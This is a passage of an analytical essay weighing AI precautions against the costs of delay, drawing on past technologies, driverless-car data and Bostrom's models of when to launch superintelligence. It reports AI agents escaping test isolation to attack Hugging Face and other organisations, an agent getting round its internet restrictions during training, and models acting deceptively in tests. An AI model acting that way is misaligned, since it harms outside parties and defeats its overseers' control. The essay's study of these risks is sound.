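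The atmosphere did not ignite, the collider did not destroy the earth, and the germs did not escape. These outcomes are weak evidence about AI because nobody would be left to observe the outcome if a warning of extinction came true. The physicists could also calculate the danger from theories they had tested in other ways, whereas AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the danger from AI.

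The DNA case is more like AI in that the biologists had little data. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments, and they stopped, although many disagreed. A conference at Asilomar in California the following year let most of the work resume under strict rules but kept a ban on the most dangerous experiments. The rules became looser as evidence of safety accumulated. Berg said in 2007 that the scientists had overestimated the risks but that caution had been sensible when they lacked data.

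This was largely a false alarm, but the main pause lasted only months and people could easily end it, so it was probably not overcautious. The pause was easier to arrange than one in AI because the American government paid for much of the research and could make the rules a condition of its grants. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, no company stopped.

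### Comparing AI with past technologies

Past cases are most useful as a guide to AI where the same mistakes would have similar consequences. The features that matter most are whether people would survive an error, whether they would notice it in time, whether the builders warned of it, and whether anyone could withdraw the product.

| Technology | Would people survive an error? | Would they notice in time? | Did builders warn? | Could anyone withdraw it? |
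|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Most would | No, harm built up over decades | No | Yes, though it took decades |
| Nuclear power | Most would | Usually, after an accident | Some engineers did | Yes, at a high price |
| Combined DNA, as feared in 1974 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Not once a germ had spread |
| Atomic bomb igniting the air | No | No | They raised the question | No |
| AI models in use today | Most would | Sometimes | Yes | Only if the company runs them |
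| AI that could escape human control | Perhaps not | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |

AI errors have already killed people, including a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018. None has threatened humanity as a whole, so people can still learn from ordinary uses of AI by trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to continue. They compare AI accidents to nuclear plant accidents, which mostly harm people nearby, so each country has a reason to prevent its own. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious failure to control a superhuman AI would kill everyone, leaving no one to learn from it.

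Errors are harder to notice when a system can hide them, and researchers have already seen leading models behave deceptively in tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to check it. This gives developers an advantage over Kehoe's critics, who had to wait for independent scientists to study lead, but only if the checks improve at least as fast as the systems do.

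AI is much closer to the DNA research than to leaded petrol in how far the people developing it have warned of its risks. *Four mindset disagreements* cites a 2022 survey in which 48% of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance that the long-term effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad. Only 17% of those invited replied, and worried researchers may have been more willing to reply. Even so, the lead industry had no comparable group of worried engineers.

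Whether a company can withdraw an AI model depends on how it released the model. The company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if it has published the model's files, anyone may have a copy. Withdrawal also becomes harder as hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on a product.

The models in use today therefore resemble past technologies fairly closely, except that no one can recall a model once it is published. The AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear resembles only the case of the nuclear bomb that might have ignited the atmosphere, and no one can calculate its danger as physicists did for the bomb. Much of the dispute is about how today's models would turn into the AI they fear. If AI improves gradually, smaller failures should come first and people can learn from them, but if it improves very fast, the lessons may come too late.

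### Precautions that looked excessive

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a passage of text. OpenAI feared people would use the full version to produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small one. It released larger versions in stages and the full version in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates had already published their own copy of the full version in August.

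OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 by nine months and used the time to study possible misuse. GPT-2 was far weaker than models that millions of people now use, and critics often cite the delay as a false alarm. Holding back a research tool for that long did little harm, but it may also have achieved little, since others could copy the model so quickly. The main damage may have been to the credibility of later warnings.

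Biological weapons are a more serious fear. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to some models because they could not rule out that the models would help untrained people make such weapons. The research organisation Active Site then tested how much AI helped beginners in a laboratory, randomly assigning 153 people to work with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. In results published in 2026, 5.2% of those with AI finished the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

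Those percentages represent about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. If AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in three chance of showing it clearly. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks, but much weaker evidence against a modest effect.

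It also can't show what later models can do, or how much AI helps people who already have training. Companies released several generations of stronger models before and after the results appeared. This is a general problem in testing AI, because a careful trial takes months to run and analyse, so developers usually have to choose safeguards for a new model using evidence about an old one. The 2025 safeguards may have been unnecessary for the models they covered, but with so many lives at stake, even a small chance that they were needed could have justified them.

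### Safeguards and forecasts that failed

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents for hacking ability and had meant to keep them isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

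At the end of July, Anthropic said that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, some of them as early as April. In September OpenAI reported that an agent in training had got round restrictions on its internet access, and it paused training of its most capable models.

The harm was limited, and a single escape might have been bad luck, but several escapes at two companies within six months suggest that the developers were too sure of their safeguards. They were also not cautious enough, at least in the hacking tests. There is an obvious risk that a system trained to break into computers will break into the wrong one, and an independent check of the barriers would have been a small expense compared with the damage such a system could do.

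These incidents also weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurances, that a system has to prove itself in less important settings before anyone gives it access to important ones. The agents reached real companies during the tests that were supposed to come first. But the victim of the largest attack discovered it before the developer did, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to strengthen the defences of everyone AI might harm.

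Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. The founders of AI research hoped in 1956 to make major progress with ten people in two months. More recently, experts have tended to expect too little progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, specialists gave an AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with strong records gave it 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says recent results suggest that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

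Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that test scores exaggerate what AI can do at work. An AI that passes a law exam may still be unable to prepare a case, so forecasters could underestimate future test scores and still be right that AI will change the economy slowly. They also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, which can be checked more directly. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This result makes the prediction look less likely to be right than it did in 2025, but does not quite refute it, because people often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised that objection to an earlier test.

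### The dispute over pace in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must slow the pace at which they make AI more capable. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a column first published in the Financial Times, summarises his two main reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it increasingly helped to build the next generation of AI, and in the Hugging Face attack, a large group of agents had pursued targets nobody had given them.

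Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, check that the companies kept their safety commitments, and report incidents. Second, governments would allow leading companies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, even though it would be hard to check that everyone complied. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, also supported Amodei.

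Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested a few days later that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Delaying a model is a sensible policy for dangers a company can find by testing its own product. It does less to address a race between companies, because a company that delays may lose customers to one that doesn't.

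President Trump rejected limits on AI and stressed competition with China. If a Chinese company would build the same system a few months later with weaker safeguards, an American pause could increase the danger. But that risk also makes an agreement with China more valuable, and it doesn't justify skipping precautions that take little time. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

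Many people suspect the companies' motives. The Irish Times column suggests that they may want relief from an extremely expensive race, a cartel protected by friendly regulators, a way to forestall stricter rules, or to seem important to national security. Andreessen made a similar charge in 2023, using an old comparison with Prohibition, when sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers grew rich from the ban. He thought the leading AI companies would profit from licensing as the bootleggers had from Prohibition. Andreessen has his own interest in opposing licensing. Guzman (2023) notes in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* that AI is central to many of the start-ups he invests in.

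A self-interested warning is weaker evidence than a disinterested one, but it can still be evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. A developer has an 80% chance of calling for a slowdown if the danger is serious and a 40% chance if it isn't, because a slowdown would also help its business. If the developer calls for a slowdown, the outsider's estimate should rise to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.36), or about 18%. If the developer were equally likely to call for one either way, the estimate should stay at 10%. Actions that cost a company money, such as OpenAI's pause in training, are usually better evidence than essays.

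The suspicions also matter more for some of Amodei's proposals than for others. An agreement among the leading companies to limit progress could protect them from competitors, so someone without a stake in those companies would need to set its terms. Evaluators inside Anthropic would mainly inconvenience Anthropic. They would also address the argument that builders are overconfident, because the public would no longer have to take a developer's word that a test was isolated. They wouldn't have to slow anyone down, so the objections from Zuckerberg and Trump have little force against them.

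On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed an accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. It is not legally binding, so a company could abandon it if an auditor found something serious.

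## The cost of delaying advanced AI and of launching it too early

Slowing AI down postpones its benefits, including saved lives, as well as its dangers. Driverless cars are the clearest case so far because people can count crashes.

### Driverless cars

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, modelled what would happen if regulators kept driverless cars off the road until they were nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their 500 scenarios.

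| | Early sales | Late sales |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Years until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison, and selling the cars early saves more lives in the long run in every scenario. The result comes mainly from assuming that the cars become safer as they are driven. In the early scenario, they are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before anyone can buy one in the late scenario. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths, so she thought the right answer probably lay between the two. Her husband ran a company that was developing driverless vehicles, though RAND says this did not influence the report.

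Nobody sold such a car in 2020, but Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public that October. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research institute of American car insurers, compared the taxis with human drivers in the same areas over 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports Waymo's own figures, which cover 271 million miles up to June 2026 and show 82% fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer than Waymo would expect from human drivers.

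Waymo had to estimate how many injury crashes people don't report to the police. With that estimate included, Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives rates of 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres for Waymo and 2.34 for people. Clubic puts the correction at 32%, and without it Waymo's rate would still be about three-quarters lower. Other limits are harder to correct. The comparison excludes motorways, it hardly ever snows in the cities it covers, and Waymo could not match the time of day. Many people also drive old cars. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) think the figures mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works, which is also available in new cars with human drivers. In Austin, the IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than people's.

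The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and about 37,000 people died on their roads in 2016. At that rate, 271 million miles would lead to about 3.3 deaths, and cars half as deadly would cause about 1.7. The chance of seeing at most one death would be 16% at the 2016 rate and 50% at half that rate, so such a record could not settle which rate was true. Some deaths are also hard to classify. *Data*, an article on Waymo's crashes in Phoenix, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him.

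By Waymo's figures, its taxis avoid about three injury crashes per million miles. If a city refuses a fleet that would drive 10 million miles a year, it might have about 30 more injury crashes a year. The true number is probably lower, because the taxis often drive empty between passengers and so replace less human driving than their mileage suggests.

This record supports RAND's claim that a long delay can lead to deaths. It gives less support to the idea that self-driving cars must go on general sale before they can become much safer, since Waymo made its cars much safer with a small fleet in a few cities. The small fleet also limited how many people a mistake could harm before engineers corrected it. Nobody could count on having time for such a correction if the first serious mistake might kill everyone.

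### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers that possibility and still finds a case for launching superintelligence fairly soon. He compares the launch to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that worked as intended could cure disease and ageing. He counts only the interests of people alive now.

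In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true when x is below about 97%. If success extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The result therefore depends on how much longer people would live after a success.

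It also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. In later versions, Bostrom discounts future years, typically by 3% per year. If m is the yearly chance of death and ρ is the discount rate, a remaining life is worth 1/(m + ρ) years. That is about 18 years for people today and 33 after a successful launch, so the limit falls from 97% to 44%.

| Remaining years after a success | Highest risk worth taking, no discounting | With 3% discounting |
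|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 15% |
| 200 | 80% | 36% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 44% |

Bostrom also allows for people valuing extra years less when they already have many. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, although the simple model rates it as an even bet. The adjustment he takes from health economics matters much less than discounting, lowering the 97% limit only to about 93%. A better quality of life would raise the limits, from 44% to 72% if life after a success were twice as good.

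### Choosing a launch date

Bostrom's next model lets people postpone the launch while researchers make it safer, although some people die in the meantime. A simplified version keeps only those two effects. Let m be the yearly death rate, P the chance that a launch kills everyone, and k the rate at which safety research reduces P from its starting value P₀. Someone alive today gains only if she survives the wait and the launch succeeds, so the best time t for her maximises

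e^(−mt) × (1 − P), where P = P₀e^(−kt).

Waiting slightly longer lowers her chance of surviving the wait at a rate of m, and raises the chance of a successful launch at a rate of kP/(1 − P). At the best moment these are equal, so

P/(1 − P) = m/k.

An average of 40 remaining years means m is 2.5% a year. If k is 25% a year, m/k is 0.1, and the best time to launch is when P has fallen to 1/11, or about 9%. If P starts at 30%, that takes ln(0.30/0.0909)/0.25, or about 4.8 years. Her chance of benefiting is then about 81%, compared with 70% for an immediate launch.

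| Yearly fall in risk (k) | Best risk at launch | Wait if risk starts at 30% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | None | 11 years |
| 5% | 33% | None | 18 years |
| 10% | 20% | 4.1 years | 14 years |
| 25% | 9% | 4.8 years | 8.7 years |
| 100% | 2% | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |

The longest waits come from a high starting risk and fairly slow progress in safety research. The wait is short if progress is very fast, because the danger soon becomes small. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the delay. For example, if the risk starts at 30% and falls by 5% of its value each year, the first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 70% to 71.5%, a relative increase of about 2.1%, while 2.5% of people die.

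Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 4.9 years, compared with 4.8 in the simplified version, because it includes the years people enjoy while they wait and the deaths that still occur after a success. Discounting by 3% a year lengthens the wait only to 5.3 years, so it affects the date much less than it affects the 97% limit. The main uncertainty is in P and k, which nobody knows. Both versions also assume that somebody controls the launch date and that no rival will launch first.

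The death rate of 2.5% is an average, and people above and below it would want different launch dates. With the same starting risk of 30% and progress of 25% a year, someone with a 10% yearly chance of dying would want to wait about ten weeks, while someone whose chance stayed at 0.1% would want to wait 17 years. Bostrom accepts that old and sick people should generally prefer an earlier launch. He adds that a society that gives priority to its worst-off members would launch sooner than these averages suggest.

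Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could deploy, because they can then study that system and use it to help with the research. In his more detailed models, it is often best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

Developers could use such a pause for tests, though the tests in his model are crude. A system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. If nobody changed the system between tests, one with a 10% risk would pass three in a row 73% of the time, one with a 20% risk 51% of the time, and one with a 95% risk about one time in 8,000. The tests would therefore catch a very dangerous system but hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The pause has option value only if developers are willing to hold back a system that fails.

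### Objections to Bostrom's models

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born, but Bostrom's models give their lives no weight. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, m in the simplified formula is the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. If that chance is 0.1%, the best wait in the main example rises from 4.8 years to 17, and the risk at launch falls from 9% to 0.4%.

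Bostrom had argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He has told critics that he does not consider the interests of existing people the whole of ethics, though they may be one part of a more complete view. He also thinks governments give little weight to people in the far future, which is a good reason to study how the timing of a launch affects people alive today. But a calculation that leaves out future generations cannot settle when to launch, and he writes that his paper does not by itself support any particular policy.

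Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the chance of universal death could instead stand for the share of people who die. Almost everybody would find a launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity monstrous, but it would then pass the simple test, because the surviving 3% would live for 1,400 years and the average for everyone would be 42 years instead of 40.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, which does not make a risk acceptable. He also thought that killing people by lottery might be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead. The first reply is correct, but it makes the 97% limit much less useful as a guide to action. The gamble may even be worse than the certain deaths, because the surviving 3% of humanity could have descendants. Even the launch date that maximizes life expectancy can carry a high risk.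 If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, that date in his model is about nine years away, when there is still a 32% chance that everyone dies.

His models treat death as the worst outcome. Some critics fear that a superintelligence could leave people alive in permanent servitude, perhaps under whoever controlled it. If a failure were as bad as a success is good, the limit in the simple model would fall from 97% to about 49%.

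Medicine may also advance without superintelligence. If it cut the death rate by nine-tenths, the best wait in the main example would rise to nearly 14 years. In a larger example, Bostrom suggests that people who expect age-related decline to fall that much within five years might sensibly wait 50 years to launch. Critics complained that he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. He replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, but that weaker AI might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause late. If weaker AI does turn out to be good at medical research, there is much less reason to hurry to superintelligence.

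In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence, and concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. A majority vote to launch would still expose the minority to a danger they had rejected, but a company that launched without asking would risk billions of other people's lives on the basis of numbers nobody can check.

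### Higher incomes and the risk of extinction

In 2024 the economist Charles Jones studied how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction in any given year. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer.

Suppose, for example, that the AI raises incomes by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing extinction. People can switch it off at any time and keep the income they have gained, and they now value a year of life at six times their yearly spending. Another year of growth is worth 10% of yearly spending but carries a 1% chance of losing everything, so people should switch the AI off once they value a year of life at ten times their yearly spending.

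| How extra income affects well-being | When to stop | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same amount | After 40 years | 33% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | After 4.5 years | 4% |

The growth and the yearly danger are the same in both rows. In the second row, people soon have most of the benefits that money can bring, so they have less reason to risk their lives for more money. Jones also found that people should tolerate much more danger if AI reduces death rates. People would then be risking years of life to gain more years of life, which is why Bostrom's limits are so high.

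### Pacing AI with a deadline

A government that slows AI down may want to promise that the danger will stay below a ceiling and that the delay will not let a rival take the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a government can keep both promises.

The numbers in the main example are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming the best experts at nearly every mental task, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A rival would need about another year to catch up, so development can take at most 30 months.

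Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If they used all the developer's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task about 17 months. At half the assumed productivity, it would take 34 months, and the government would have to break one of its promises. No schedule works if productivity is below 57% of the assumed level. The result therefore depends on the lowest productivity the government cannot rule out, and nobody has measured the productivity of safety research.

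Gan also describes a schedule that would keep both promises if productivity were at least 69% of the assumed level. For the first year, the developer uses all its computing power for safety research. It then carries out the original 18-month programme. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the programme needs only an eighth of the total at each stage instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. Even at the minimum productivity, this schedule reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

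The assumed productivity comes from another guess by the AI Futures Project, that a strict safety regime would reduce the 75% risk to about 40%. Gan's own assumptions are that the regime amounts to a one-year pause at the start and that the developer follows the rules.

Gan's schedule puts the pause at the beginning, while Bostrom would usually pause near the end. In Gan's example, safety research is equally productive throughout, and what researchers learn early protects every later model. Bostrom expects the most useful research to become possible only once the final system exists. If he is right, a year of early research would achieve less than Gan assumes. But pausing late is also dangerous, because three-quarters of the total hazard in Gan's full-speed example comes in the last three months. A developer that waited too long to pause would already have exceeded the ceiling.

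### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. According to Axios' *First look*, the group proposes that the United States, China and other major powers agree on a slowdown that each could verify, and delay superintelligence until 2040. AI companies would reveal everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe the plan as roughly a decade of slower and more open development. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that he is not against growth, but that people have to avoid AI's dangers to benefit from it.

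About 620 million people would die in a decade at today's rate. Superintelligence could not save all of them even if it worked perfectly, because new treatments take time to test and to reach everyone. But needlessly delaying it by ten years could still be one of the most harmful precautions ever taken.

Whether the delay is needless depends mainly on how dangerous a launch would be without it. If the risk starts at 75% and falls by 10% a year, the simplified formula gives a best wait of about 13 years, even counting only people alive today. If the risk starts at 10% and falls at the same rate, the best wait is zero. Someone who shares the AI Futures Project's view of the danger can therefore support a long delay without giving any weight to future generations.

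The formula assumes that safety research continues during the delay and that everyone waits. Bostrom warns that a ban could drive the work into secret programmes or less cooperative countries, and that a temporary pause could become permanent. AI might also advance dangerously fast after a pause if computer hardware kept improving during it. The proposal's provisions for verification and slow AI progress are meant to address some of these problems, but the plan depends on rival governments keeping their agreement for more than a decade.

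### When a rival may not wait

A developer that expects its rival to launch anyway may see little point in waiting. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even an enormous danger may then fail to deter either side, because a catastrophe would harm both no matter which one caused it.

Suppose the winner of a race gains 10 units and the loser gains nothing. Whoever launches has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each side loses 1,000 units. A developer that launches can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −91. If it waits and its rival launches, it can expect −100. Launching is slightly better for the developer, although both sides would be far better off if nobody launched. A catastrophe ten times as bad would not change this, because both figures would fall by 900 units.

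The conclusion assumes that the rival is certain to launch and exactly as likely as the developer to cause a catastrophe. Waiting is better if there is more than a 9% chance that the rival will also hold back for good. It is also better if it gives the rival time to be more careful, reducing the risk from 10% to below 9.1%. In both cases, a worse catastrophe does strengthen the reason to wait. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides hold back if the catastrophe is bad enough compared with the prize, but argues that this model describes the choice before a race begins. The two models differ mainly in whether a developer can still hope that its rival will hold back.

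Tan suggests making developers liable for the harm they cause and sharing the prize between the winner and the loser. In the example, an equal split would remove the advantage of launching first. Liability is less convincing against extinction, because no one would be left to claim damages. Tan argues that it could still deter a reckless launch, because the faults that might cause extinction could also cause smaller disasters that the developer would have to pay for.

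Tan also expects smaller disasters to barely slow the race, because the winner would still take nearly everything. But OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 is some evidence that even a minor failure can make a leading developer stop for a while.
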